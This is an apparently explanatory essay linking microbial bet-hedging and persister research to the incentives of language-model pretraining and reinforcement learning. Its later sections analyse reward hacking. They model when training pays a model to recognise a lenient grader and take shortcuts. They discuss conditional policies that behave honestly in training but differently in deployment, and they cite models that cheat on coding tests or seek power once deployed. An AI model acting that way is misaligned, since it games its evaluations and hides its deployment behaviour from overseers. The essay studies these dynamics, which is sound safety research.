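Some bacteria divide every twenty minutes, so researchers can follow hundreds of generations within weeks. They can also grow a culture from one cell, so genetic differences are unlikely to explain variety among its descendants, whereas researchers could not rule out those differences using the desert records. They also choose when a microbe's surroundings change, and in some species they can alter how often cells switch phenotype.

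### Bacteria that survive antibiotics without resistance

In the 1940s J. W. Bigger treated bacteria with penicillin and found that about one in a million survived, as Levien, Min and colleagues (2020) recount in *Non-genetic variability*. Such survivors, called *persisters*, are not resistant mutants, because the populations that grow from them are as sensitive to the drug as the original one. Either a few cells were already dormant when Bigger added the penicillin, which would be hedging, or a few reacted to it in time, which would be sensing.

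In 2004 Nathalie Balaban and colleagues studied two mutants of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that produce unusually many persisters, and showed that the cells that survived an antibiotic had been growing slowly or not at all before it was added. They grew the bacteria in narrow grooves under a microscope, so that each cell's descendants formed a line. They added ampicillin, which mainly kills growing cells, washed it out after about five hours and noted which cells started to divide again. They then used the earlier images to check how those cells had been growing before the treatment.

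The two mutants formed persisters under different conditions. In the first, persisters formed when the culture ran out of food, and hardly any formed during growth. Given fresh food, most cells began growing within about 40 minutes, but the persisters took about 14 hours. In the second, persisters kept appearing during growth. They divided about a tenth as fast as normal cells and passed the slow state on for several generations.

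This confirms a premise of hedging, that some cells take on the protective phenotype before the stress that makes it useful, but it doesn't test whether the switching rates are the best ones. Browning and Hamis (2025) report in *Phenotypic heterogeneity in temporally fluctuating environments* that high-persistence mutants have an advantage where stress is frequent but can lose to other strains where stress is rarer, which is the direction theory predicts.

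Some persistence is a response to a cue rather than random switching. In the first mutant the trigger is starvation, a cue about food rather than antibiotics. According to Genome Biology's *How bacteria fight antibiotics* (2004), a companion paper from Stanford University found that certain antibiotics set off the SOS response, a reaction to DNA damage. Rapacka-Zdonczyk adds that in *E. coli* a change of food source can produce drug-tolerant cells through a known signalling molecule.

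More recent evidence suggests that starvation plays a larger role. In *A link between aging and persistence*, the researchers let *E. coli* reach steady growth in a microscope device before adding ampicillin, and no cells survived. When they added the drug only an hour after loading the cells, 1.2% survived. Before treatment, these survivors were about a third the size of the other cells, which suggests that they had become dormant during an earlier food shortage and had not yet resumed growing.

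A microscope can follow only a limited number of cells, though, and could easily miss persisters as rare as Bigger's. Balaban's team had found normal *E. coli* persisters too rare to study under a microscope and relied on bulk cultures, in which the number of persisters rose during growth. It is therefore still unclear how often normal *E. coli* cells become persisters at random while food lasts. Starvation also does not explain why one cell stays dormant when its identical neighbour starts growing again, so chance probably matters even when there is a cue.

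### Yeast that switches quickly or slowly

Persistence experiments show that cells switch, but to test whether a switching rate suits an environment, researchers must control both. In 2008 Acar and colleagues engineered yeast cells that moved at random between two states of the gene network for digesting the sugar galactose. Each state gave faster growth in a different environment. The team made a fast-switching and a slow-switching strain and alternated the two environments. The fast switchers grew more when the environment changed often, and the slow switchers grew more when it changed rarely.

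The yeast result fits Kussell and Leibler's model, in which switching too slowly delays adaptation after a change and switching too often leaves more cells in a state that grows poorly. The experiment compared only two switching rates, so it supports the prediction that faster switching is better when the environment changes more often, but it cannot show that the best rate is one over the average time between changes. *Stochastic Switching Induced Adaptation in a Starved Escherichia coli Population* adds that slow switchers need a larger starting population to survive a change.

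Stajic, Bank and Gordo (2022), in *Adaptive Potential of Epigenetic Switching During Adaptation to Fluctuating Environments*, compared random switching with genetic mutation. They put the gene *URA3* near the end of a yeast chromosome, where the cell's silencing proteins turn it on and off at random. Yeast needs the gene to grow without the nutrient uracil, but the gene makes the drug 5-FOA lethal. These cells switched at a rate of about one in a hundred. The competing strain lacked a silencing protein and relied on mutations, which were about a thousand times rarer.

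Each population started with one switcher for every hundred non-switchers. Stajic and colleagues alternated the two conditions every one, two or four days, with 24 populations on each schedule. After four days, switchers outnumbered non-switchers in all 72 populations, and at the end they made up more than 90% of the cells in 66 of them.

When the drug was always present, the switchers averaged 98% of the cells after three days. Then non-switchers with helpful mutations spread, and by day 16 the switchers' average share had fallen to 59%. This fits the theory, since a mutant that keeps the gene off avoids the switchers' disadvantage of continually producing cells that the drug kills. But mutation also mattered in the changing environments. On the one-day schedule, some clones could still grow in both conditions even after the researchers blocked the silencing proteins, so mutations had given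 them another way to do it.

### A bacterium that evolved random switching

Engineered strains show when switching is an advantage, but not whether it would evolve in bacteria that don't already switch. Hubertus Beaumont and colleagues tested this in 2009 with *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that does not visibly switch. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes the design. The researchers alternated twelve populations between still and shaken broth. Every three days they spread each population on a plate, where differences between cells show up in how their colonies look. They discarded every colony that looked like the round's founding type. They then chose one colony at random from the most common new type and used it alone to start the next round.

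At first the populations adapted by mutation, with a new mutant taking over in each round. In the ninth round, bacteria that switched at random between two forms appeared in two of the twelve populations. They formed either opaque or translucent colonies, and cells from a colony of either type gave rise to both. Most cells in the opaque colonies had a thick outer capsule, and most in the translucent ones had none.

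One of these switchers differed from the original bacterium by nine mutations. The last was in *carB*, a gene for an enzyme that helps to make some of the cell's basic building blocks. When the team put this mutation alone into the original bacterium, it was enough to make the bacterium switch. But the mutation could spread only after the earlier ones had left its immediate ancestor less fit than the original.

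The discarding rule gave a large advantage to any bacterium that could quickly produce a different-looking colony, and the single founder meant that producing badly suited cells did little harm. Rainey and colleagues think these two conditions explain the result but say the experiment does not prove it. Simulations by Libby and Rainey support this explanation. In them, rare switchers could spread under such a regime even when switching slowed their growth. They could also succeed when the new types were poorly suited to their surroundings, because the new types only had to be different.

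That makes the experiment a better model of a bacterium escaping an immune system, which learns to attack common types, than of a seed facing wet and dry years. The experiment also did not compare hedging and sensing fairly, because the researchers judged all colonies on plates. A bacterium that detected shaking would have gained little unless this also changed how its colonies looked. Ordinary alternation may be less effective at producing switchers. Rainey and colleagues describe an experiment with *Salmonella* in which seven rounds of alternating selection favored genes with variable activity, but no new switching type evolved.

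### What does a response cost?

None of these experiments measured how much a sensor burdens a cell. The best-known measurements of a related burden come from the *lac* system, the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest lactose and normally turns on only when lactose is present. In 2005 Erez Dekel and Uri Alon turned these genes on with a chemical that the bacteria cannot digest, so the cells made the proteins but got no food from using them. At full production, growth slowed by about 4.5%.

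Dekel and Alon also measured how much the proteins speed up growth at different concentrations of lactose. They used the cost and the benefit to predict the best amount of protein for each concentration. Populations kept at a constant concentration evolved to make the predicted amount within a few hundred generations.

For a cell with a growth rate of 1 per hour, a 4.5% reduction is 0.045 per hour. In Kussell and Leibler's model, that is about the most a sensor can slow growth and still be worthwhile when two environments alternate every 100 hours. But the 4.5% reduction comes from an unnecessary response, which a sensor prevents. The sensor itself is a protein that holds the genes off until lactose arrives, and a cell needs only a few copies of it, so it presumably slows growth much less. The 4.5% also isn't a general measure of how much making protein slows growth. In 2012 Eames and Kortemme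 tested 27 redesigned versions of the system and traced most of the burden to the activity of the protein that brings lactose into the cell, rather than to making proteins.

Slow responses also put microbes at a disadvantage. Rapacka-Zdonczyk describes how a sudden dose of hydrogen peroxide can harm *E. coli* before its defences are fully active, leaving some cells with more damage and more mutations. In yeast, normal cells break down the messenger molecules for digesting galactose when glucose becomes available. Mutants that cannot do this grow just as well when the sugar supply is constant, but normal cells outgrow them when the sugars alternate. The benefit of a good response may therefore not show up in a constant environment.

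Selection can also remove a response that is no longer useful. Gore's lecture *Survival in Fluctuating Environments* describes experiments by Tagkopoulos and colleagues on *E. coli*, which encounters warmth and low oxygen together when it enters a mammal's gut. Warmth alone activates some of its genes for low oxygen. After populations evolved in conditions where warmth and low oxygen no longer occurred together, warmth stopped activating those genes. Unlike the mayflies on asphalt, these bacteria survived for enough generations to lose their response to a misleading cue.

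### How much can one cell detect?

In 2011 Raymond Cheong and colleagues exposed mouse cells to different doses of TNF, a protein that signals inflammation, and measured how strongly each cell responded at a given moment. They calculated from the overlap between responses to different doses that the pathway could carry at most about 0.92 bits, or 0.64 nats. A yes-or-no cue that is right 99% of the time carries the same amount, which is about enough to tell whether TNF is present but not to tell several doses apart.

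Later work raised the figure by measuring more of the response. In 2014 Selimkhanov and colleagues followed three signalling pathways over time in single cells and found that a full response carries considerably more information than a snapshot. This is partly because cells differ consistently from each other. These differences look like noise in a snapshot, but a longer record can separate them from the effect of the signal. In 2023 Nałęcz-Jawecki and colleagues sent random pulses of light to cells with a light-sensitive receptor and found that one pathway carried at least 6 bits an hour. This is a rate, so it does not contradict a figure of one bit for a single reading.

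These were all animal cells. The closest measurements for a microbe concern how *E. coli* swims towards food. Mattingly and colleagues reported in 2021 that the bacteria decide whether to keep swimming or turn with much less than the one bit needed to know whether they are heading the right way. They still climbed food gradients at more than half the fastest speed possible with that information. A poor sensor can evidently be useful if a cell acts on it often enough for the errors to average out.

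### Noise as a partial hedge

Errors can also average out across a population, as they did when each seed responded to its own patch of soil. The gain in growth per nat of information is largest when the sensors are poor. For example, if mistakes are fatal and two environments are equally likely, 50% of cells survive each generation without sensors, and 60% survive if each has its own sensor that is right 60% of the time. This adds ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18 nats, to growth per generation, although each sensor provides only 0.02 nats of information.

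In 2015 Wolf, Silander and van Nimwegen argued that gene regulation may start out with poor sensors. They evolved new promoters, the stretches of DNA that control how active a gene is, from random sequences in *E. coli*. These promoters were fairly steady by default. The bacterium's own promoters were noisier where many regulators acted on them, which suggests that selection favoured, or at least tolerated, the extra noise. A gene that comes under a regulator's control follows the regulator's response to the environment, but it also picks up the regulator's random fluctuations. If the response is poor, the fluctuations still spread cells over several levels of gene activity, and the cells with a suitable level multiply. Mutations can then gradually improve the response.

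The link between noise and regulation does not appear in every dataset. Viney and Reece cite an earlier analysis in which *E. coli* promoters that respond to the environment were no noisier than others, although yeast genes that respond to it do seem to be noisier. They also describe a comparison of two yeast strains in which the strain with noisier gene activity did better at high doses of an antibiotic and the steadier strain did better in other conditions. Noise therefore helps in some environments and hurts in others, as expected if it is a form of hedging.

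De Groot, Tjalma and colleagues (2023), in *Effective bet-hedging through growth rate dependent stability*, consider a simpler kind of feedback. Gene activity is generally noisier in slow-growing cells, so these cells may switch phenotype more often. A cell with the wrong phenotype would keep switching until it found one that let it grow fast, and would then become stable. It wouldn't need a sensor for the particular condition it faced. This could help explain how *E. coli* can grow in water made with heavy hydrogen, which it has almost certainly never met in nature.

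We can add this feedback to the earlier two-environment model, with spells of 100 hours and a growth difference Δ of 1 per hour. Ordinary random switching loses 4.9 nats per spell at its best rate. If badly adapted cells switch ten times as fast as well-adapted ones, the loss falls to about 3.2 nats. If well-adapted cells never switched and badly adapted ones switched at a rate of 1 per hour, the loss would be 0.69 nats, the same as the delay loss of a sensor with a one-hour response. Random switching and sensing are therefore the two ends of a continuum, along which a cell's chance of switching depends increasingly on whether its phenotype suits the environment.

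The continuum is less complete when there are many possible phenotypes. A cell can detect from its growth rate that something is wrong, but not which phenotype would suit it better, so most switches lead to another unsuitable one. De Groot and colleagues find that the feedback still helps then, but their evidence is mathematical. Nobody has yet shown that microbes evolved noisier gene activity at slow growth because of this benefit.

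### Cells that both sense and vary

Yeast combines sensing with variation. All the cells sense glucose and repress the genes for digesting other sugars while it lasts, but some repress them more strictly than others. In *Different Levels of Catabolite Repression Optimize Growth in Stable and Variable Environments*, New, Cerulus and colleagues (2014) used evolved yeasts to compare the advantages and disadvantages of different degrees of repression. Strict repression suits constant glucose, while looser repression prepares cells for a change. According to *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs*, a genetically uniform population can contain both kinds of cell. The loosely controlled cells grow more slowly on glucose but adapt sooner when it runs out, so the variation hedges the population against a change in food.

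When yeast moves from glucose to maltose, a substantial fraction of the cells may not resume growth for the rest of the experiment. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy* models this difference between cells as bet-hedging and finds that the best population never needs more than two phenotypes, even when cells could adopt any phenotype in a continuous range.

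Producing a mixture of cell types can be an advantage even in an environment that never changes, so it is not always a hedge. In a medium with both glucose and galactose, some cells of a yeast clone activate their galactose genes and others do not. *Negative frequency‐dependent interactions can underlie phenotypic heterogeneity in a clonal microbial population* describes experiments with two engineered strains, one that always activated the genes and one that never did. Each strain could invade a population of the other when it was rare, probably because cells face less competition for the sugar that fewer cells are using.

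Few experiments have directly compared a sensing strain with a random switcher, and this is still true of recent work. Acar's team compared two random switchers, and Stajic and colleagues compared a random switcher with a strain that relied on mutation. The closest recent study, *Bet hedging in a unicellular microalga* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examines both sensing and random switching in one species, the freshwater alga *Haematococcus pluvialis*. This alga has mobile cells, which swim and divide quickly, and non-mobile cells, which have thicker walls and withstand stress better.

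In fresh medium with no added stress, cultures that began with only mobile cells produced some non-mobile ones within a day. By day three these were almost 10% of the population, although nutrients were still plentiful. With a little salt in the medium, about half the cells were non-mobile from the first day. At higher salt concentrations, every cell had stopped swimming by day two. The alga therefore seems to produce a few non-mobile cells all the time as a hedge, and many more when it detects salt.

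Tang and colleagues then tested cultures with different starting mixtures. They measured growth over 11 days in good conditions and, separately, survival over 10 days of stress. The last two columns of the table show growth multiplied by survival, a rough estimate of how a population would do over one good period and one stressful period in a row.

| Starting population | Growth in good conditions (non-mobile = 1) | Survival in salt | Survival in hydrogen peroxide | Growth × survival in salt | Growth × survival in peroxide |
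|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mobile | 7.9 | 9.7% | 2% | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| 80% mobile | 5.1 | 18.7% | 6% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 20% mobile | 2.0 | 22% | 14.3% | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| All non-mobile | 1.0 | 48.1% | 36% | 0.48 | 0.36 |

By this estimate, the mixture with 80% mobile cells does best if the stress is salt, the non-mobile population if it is peroxide, and the mobile population if it is drying out, which 43% of that population survived. Tang and colleagues regard the mixtures' intermediate results as evidence of hedging, but almost any mixture of two types would produce them. A mixed population that outgrew both pure ones over repeated changes would be stronger evidence. To find out how much the alga's sensing adds to its hedging, researchers would also need a strain that makes non-mobile cells at the usual low rate but cannot respond to salt.

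## Does training a model reward the same things as natural selection?

The long-term growth rate of a plant lineage is the average logarithm of its growth factor per generation, and most of the theory of sensing and hedging follows from that. Pretraining a language model also improves an average logarithm, that of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. Reinforcement learning usually improves the plain average of reward instead, so it rewards the use of cues differently and doesn't reward hedging.

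### Pretraining is Kelly's problem

A model's *log loss* on a fragment of text is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to that fragment coming next. The loss is 0.69 nats if *q* is one half and infinite if *q* is zero. Pretraining lowers the average loss over the whole collection of documents.

A gambler who spreads all his capital over the horses in a race ends up with the share he bet on the winner, multiplied by the odds. He can't change the odds, so the growth of his capital depends on the logarithm of that share. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) defines Kelly's strategy as the one that maximises the expected logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, which is the same as minimising expected log loss. The probability that a model gives to a whole document is the product of the probabilities it gives to the fragments, so, like the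 size of a lineage, it becomes zero if any one factor is zero.

The value of a contextual cue in pretraining is therefore an amount of information:

gain = *H*(next fragment | text so far) − *H*(next fragment | text so far and cue).

This is the *conditional mutual information* between the cue and the next fragment, meaning how much the cue reduces uncertainty about the fragment once the text is known. Suppose the next word is "colour" or "color" with equal probability, and the web address of the page predicts the spelling correctly 80% of the time. A model that uses the address can lower its average loss on this word by 0.193 nats, the same as the value of the October rain to Cohen's seeds. If the address is right only 55% of the time, the gain is 0.005 nats. If the writer has already mentioned a "theatre" and a "kerb", the address barely lowers the loss.

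A language model can give a fragment any probability from zero to one, so it can get the full value of a very accurate cue, which Cohen's seeds could not. Even a weak cue lowers the best achievable loss if it adds new information about the next fragment.

The model gets all of this gain only if it uses the right probabilities. *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments* (2022) shows that a gambler's growth rate is the mutual information minus the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the true probabilities and the ones the gambler uses. The KL divergence of *Q* from *P* is the average of ln(*P*/*Q*) over outcomes drawn from *P*, and it is zero only when *P* and *Q* match. A model that treated the 80% cue as 95% accurate would keep 0.05 of its 0.19 nats.

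Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested several such cues. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, and put a cue in front of 90% of the documents. Web addresses lowered the training loss from the start, but quality scores and topic labels made no clear difference. Classifiers generated those scores and labels from the documents' text, so the model could probably infer much of the same information from that text.

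The theoretical gain also assumes that the cue is present when the model needs it. Higuchi, Nishikawa and Kawata (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages with labels that identified the hidden rules behind each text. The labels helped when a prompt was long enough to reveal the rules but hurt when it was too short.

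### Reinforcement learning maximises average reward

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards from separate tasks, so a score of zero on one doesn't reduce what the model can earn on the next. For a given input, the average reward is

Σ π(*y* | *x*) *r*(*x*, *y*),

where *r* is the expected reward for output *y*. The policy's probabilities enter this sum without a logarithm, so shifting probability from a worse output to a better one always raises it. Some single output is always at least as good as any mixture.

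*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares natural selection with maximizing average reward, using copies of an AI agent. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of rounds and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%, and only the rewarded copies reproduce. If all copies face the same condition in each round, the fastest-growing lineage is one in which 80% of copies complete the task, although each copy is then rewarded only 68% of the time. If each copy faces its own condition, the best policy is always to complete the task, which earns a reward 80% of the time. Maximizing average reward also favors always completing the task, even when all copies face the same condition.

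They also trained small neural networks on a version of this problem with 144 situations. One network learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and kept practising on all its past observations. After 20,000 rounds, a lineage that followed its predictions would have grown 0.0011 nats per round more slowly than the best possible lineage. Another network had the same information and memory but learned by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely. It moved towards always taking the more frequently rewarded action in each situation. Its shortfall was 1.1 nats and still rising.

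Some popular algorithms don't maximise the average reward. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what several algorithms maximise when every answer is either right or wrong. If *f* is the probability of a right answer to a prompt, REINFORCE maximises the average of *f* across prompts. Training only on correct samples roughly maximises the average of ln *f*, and GRPO, a widely used algorithm that rescales rewards by their spread, roughly maximises the average of arcsin √*f*. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a method that aims to maximise the average of ln *f* and gets closer to doing so as the model produces more samples for each prompt.

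Maximising the average logarithm of the success rate can make hedging worthwhile again, but only if all the samples face the same risk. Suppose that each time a prompt comes up, one of two hidden graders judges all the samples. One grader prefers answer 1 and is used 80% of the time, and the other prefers answer 2. An algorithm that maximises the average logarithm does best by giving answer 1 in 80% of samples, as in Kelly's problem. If each sample had its own grader, always giving answer 1 would be best. GRPO's objective favours always giving answer 1 in both cases. It does so even with a shared grader because arcsin √*f* and arcsin √(1 − *f*) add up to a constant, where *f* is the fraction of samples that give answer 1.

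### The value of a cue with two contexts

Under average reward, a cue is valuable only if it leads to better behaviour, which requires the best behaviour to differ between contexts. For example, a coding model might be trained on two kinds of task. In context A a program runs some tests, and in context B a person also reads the code. The model can take a shortcut that passes the tests or write a careful solution. In A the shortcut earns 1 and the careful solution 0.9, since careful solutions occasionally fail a test. In B the careful solution earns 0.8 and the shortcut 0.3.

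Let ε be the share of tasks in context B. Let *d*_A be the loss in A from using B's best behaviour, here 0.1, and *d*_B the loss in B from using A's best behaviour, here 0.5. A model with a perfect cue loses nothing. Without a cue, it loses ε*d*_B on average if it always takes the shortcut and (1 − ε)*d*_A if it is always careful. Alternating at random gives a loss between these two, so the best it can do is choose the smaller one:

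value of a perfect cue = min(ε*d*_B, (1 − ε)*d*_A).

Bergstrom and Lachmann give the special case in which the wrong choice earns nothing. In our example, if 10% of tasks are in context B (ε = 0.1), the two losses are 0.05 and 0.09, and the cue is worth the smaller, 0.05. The cue's value rises with ε until the two losses are equal, then falls. They are equal at ε = *d*_A/(*d*_A + *d*_B), which is one task in six here. The value depends directly on the payoffs, so multiplying every reward by ten multiplies it by ten, unlike the value of a cue to a lineage for which mistakes are fatal.

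Sensing the context is worth less when a single strategy does well in both contexts. Suppose the model could write a careful solution and special-case the few tests it would otherwise fail. This compromise earns 0.98 in A and 0.75 in B, which is 0.02 and 0.05 less than the best strategy for each. The value of sensing is the smallest average loss among strategies that ignore the context, and the compromise adds a third strategy to that comparison.

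| Share of tasks in B | Loss if always shortcut | Loss if always careful | Loss if always compromise | Value of cue without the compromise | Value with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| One in six | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.025 | 0.083 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| 90% | 0.450 | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

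The compromise matters most when the cue would be most valuable without it. When nearly all tasks are of one kind, a specialist does better than the generalist. If one behaviour were best in both contexts, the cue would have no value, even to a model that could tell the contexts apart perfectly.

### A penalty for departing from the starting model

Developers often add a penalty to keep the model close to where it started. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the standard objective, which practical algorithms only approximate:

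average reward − β × KL divergence of the starting model from the new policy.

A larger β penalizes departures from the starting model more heavily. The best policy's probability for each output is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this as updating a prior belief, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

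The penalty changes the value of weak cues. Suppose 10% of the coding tasks are in context B, the compromise is unavailable, and a cue changes the probability of B to 5% or 15%, equally often. The shortcut remains the better choice until that probability reaches one in six (about 17%), so without a penalty the cue is worth nothing.

Now let β be 0.1 and suppose the starting model chose each behaviour half the time. Without the cue, the shortcut earns 0.04 more on average, and the best policy takes it 60% of the time. With the cue, the policy can take it 67% of the time when B is less likely and 52% when B is more likely. This raises the objective by 0.0011. If *s* is the standard deviation of the shortcut's expected advantage from one signal to another, and *f* the probability of taking it without the cue, then

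gain ≈ *f*(1 − *f*)*s*² / (2β).

Any cue that affects the expected advantage gives a positive gain, but halving the effect cuts the gain to a quarter. The penalty can also make a good cue less valuable. In this example, it lowers the value of a perfect cue from 0.05 to 0.027 because it prevents the model from switching completely between behaviours.

A model trained in this way behaves partly at random because of the penalty, not because it is bet-hedging. Taking the shortcut 60% of the time lowers the average reward by 0.016 compared with always taking it, and the objective doesn't reward steadier results. If both behaviours always earned the same reward, there would be no risk to hedge, yet the model would still choose each half the time. If developers removed the penalty, the best policy would always take the shortcut, although the context would be just as uncertain. Doubling all the rewards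 would raise the shortcut's share from 60% to 69%, while doubling every growth factor of a lineage leaves its best hedge unchanged. Brennan and colleagues likewise note that maximising a learned reward doesn't necessarily make a model match the frequencies with which people reward each action.

### Where training differs from natural selection

These formulas describe which policy would score best. Training may not reach that policy, and the formulas don't determine how a model behaves in contexts where it never receives a reward.

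One difference affects only the burden of sensing. Unlike Kussell and Leibler's microbes, a language model already has much of the sensor it needs after pretraining, because recognising what kind of text it is reading lowers its log loss. Reinforcement learning only has to connect that ability to a behaviour, so the added burden may be small. The benefit of using a cue must still exceed that burden, but a smaller benefit may now be enough. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a related difference, which is that evolution selects genomes, which build brains, which then learn values. On this account, training is more like selection acting directly on whole brains that already have the concepts needed to represent various goals.

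Training also has no population of rival models in which a better one can take over. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* places the competition inside the model, between "cognitive patterns", or computations that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded actions. But a model has to try a behaviour before reward can strengthen it. The essay suggests that many current models finish training without learning some ways to cheat that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. A model that was caught and penalised for a crude trick early in training might also never try a subtler version that would have succeeded.

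Even a large reward for distinguishing contexts has no effect if the model never behaves differently in them. This weakens the predictions, but it doesn't change how much the cue would be worth. Training also has no population, and one bad episode can't drive the model extinct, which supports the conclusion that hedging has no value within a training run.

Hedging could become valuable again when families of models compete. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers a model whose copies either spend part of their resources on helping people or put everything into replication. Occasionally a failure strikes all the copies at once. If people then restore only the helpful copies, and the others cannot recover by themselves, the best share of helpful copies is the probability of a failure divided by the fraction of resources that helping takes. If failures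 occur in 2% of cycles and helping takes a tenth of resources, that share is one in five. The result is purely theoretical, and each cycle covers the training and deployment of a generation of models, which takes months to a year.

The two-context formula assumes that a model can change its behaviour in one context without affecting the other. In practice the same weights produce both behaviours, so training in one context can affect behaviour in others. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to exploit coding tests went on to misbehave in unrelated safety tasks. However, behaviour can also remain separate across contexts. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions a model from the AI company Anthropic that tried to cheat in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. The essay predicts that general patterns will have an advantage over narrow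 ones, because training strengthens them in more situations and they still work in unfamiliar ones.

Spillover makes it harder to predict behaviour outside the training contexts, and giving a model an explicit cue doesn't necessarily help. Brennan and colleagues gave one of their prediction networks an extra input that marked the situations in which people never rewarded completing the task. When they tested it in such situations with much higher stakes than any in training, it completed the task 43% of the time, compared with 8% for the same kind of network without the input.

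A model shaped by reward in training need not aim at reward, just as a mayfly shaped by natural selection follows polarised light with no concept of reproductive success. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, at least three kinds of motivation could produce the behaviour that earns the highest reward in training. A model might seek reward itself, pursue some long-term goal and behave well to gain influence later, or have a collection of narrower habits that each work in certain contexts.

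The essay predicts that a reward-seeker, a model with a long-term goal and a collection of habits would behave the same way in training but differently in deployment. In deployment, the reward-seeker would act as though it might still be in training, and the model with a long-term goal would try to gain power. The collection of habits might carry on as before.

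## When should training pay a model for detecting deployment?

Training rewards a model for telling two contexts apart only if both occur during training and different behaviour scores best in each. The gain is small if a single policy does nearly as well in both. The model also needs a cue to the context before it has to act.

### Two graders

Suppose a strict grader grades 90% of training episodes (attempts at a task) and a lenient one grades the other 10%. Honest effort scores 0.6 on average with either grader. A shortcut, such as giving a plausible but unchecked answer, scores 0.1 with the strict grader and 0.9 with the lenient one.

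A model that can't tell the graders apart does best by always making an honest effort, which earns 0.6 on average, compared with 0.18 for always taking the shortcut. A model that recognises the grader can make an honest effort with the strict one and take the shortcut with the lenient one, which earns 0.63 (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9). Detecting the grader therefore adds 0.03 to the average reward. As in the two-context formula, this gain is the share of lenient episodes (0.1) multiplied by the extra reward from the shortcut in each of them (0.3).

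Small changes to the example can reduce this gain or remove it:

| Version of the example | Best reward without a cue | Best reward with the cue | Value of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described, with a perfect cue | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.030 |
| No lenient episodes | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Lenient grader gives the shortcut only 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| A polished honest answer earns 0.59 and 0.88 | 0.619 | 0.630 | 0.011 |
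| Cue is right 95% of the time with either grader | 0.600 | 0.606 | 0.006 |
| Cue is right 90% of the time with either grader | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |
| Cue arrives after the model has submitted its answer | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 |

The polished answer is a generalist because it scores almost as well as the shortcut with the lenient grader and loses very little with the strict one. Recognising the grader therefore adds only about a third as much as before.

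The cue has to be accurate because taking the shortcut with the strict grader loses 0.5, while taking it with the lenient grader gains only 0.3. The model should therefore take the shortcut only when the probability of a lenient grader is above 62.5% (0.5/0.8). Strict episodes are nine times as common as lenient ones, so a cue that is equally accurate with both graders must be right about 94% of the time to raise the probability that far. A cue that never appears with the strict grader can help even if it misses many lenient episodes. If the lenient grader left a telltale file in half of its episodes and the strict grader never did, using the file would raise the average reward per episode by 0.015.

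Both of these graders are part of training, so the example explains why a model might learn to recognise graders, but not why it might learn to detect deployment.

### Behaviour that training never scores

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward over training inputs, so a model's behaviour on inputs that occur only in deployment normally doesn't affect its reward. A *consistent* policy makes an honest effort everywhere, while a *conditional* policy makes an honest effort in training and takes shortcuts in deployment. Both receive 0.6 from the strict grader, and they still would if the conditional policy did something far worse in deployment.

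Natural selection has the same limitation. Before there were roads, a tendency to lay eggs on asphalt neither helped nor harmed any lineage of mayflies, so selection could not remove it.

Training therefore doesn't reward a model for detecting deployment. It doesn't penalise the conditional policy either, as long as the model never mistakes training for deployment. If it made that mistake in 2% of training episodes, it would take the shortcut under the strict grader and its average reward would fall from 0.60 to 0.59. A model that already has the conditional policy could recover the lost 0.01 either by detecting deployment more accurately or by giving up the shortcuts.

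Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* suggests that such slips might gradually strengthen honest motives, even if they start out much weaker than deceptive ones, and weaken the deceptive ones. But when slips are too rare to matter, the outcome depends on how the model generalises from its training.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple version of this problem. They treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies, and training changes only how often the model follows each one. If two policies with shares *w*₁ and *w*₂ earn the same top reward *r*, and the current average reward is *R*, gradient ascent changes the balance between them at the rate

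d/d*t* ln(*w*₁/*w*₂) = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)(*r* − *R*).

While some attempts still fail, *r* is above *R*, so the policy that is already more common increases its lead. This happens even though both policies earn the same reward, because training strengthens a policy in proportion to how often the model uses it.

Suppose a model starts reinforcement learning following the consistent policy in 6% of attempts, the conditional policy in 3%, and a policy that fails the task in the other 91%. When failures have fallen to 1%, the consistent policy accounts for 96% of attempts and the conditional policy for about 3%. If we swap the two starting shares, the conditional policy ends up with 96%. The training reward is identical at every step of both runs, so developers could not tell from it which policy was becoming dominant.

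Luck also matters, because real training estimates the best change from a limited sample of attempts. In simulations by Geodesic, two equally rewarded behaviours started out equally common, but one often ended up much more common than the other. A behaviour that happened to appear more often in early samples became more common, and so appeared more often in later ones.

Training can change what a language model does as well as how often it does it, so a model isn't really a list of fixed policies. The analysis shows only that equal rewards don't imply equal outcomes. Barzdukas and colleagues built small models that behave roughly like mixtures of fixed policies, although they used artificial labels to mark the contexts.

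### Indirect ways to reward detection

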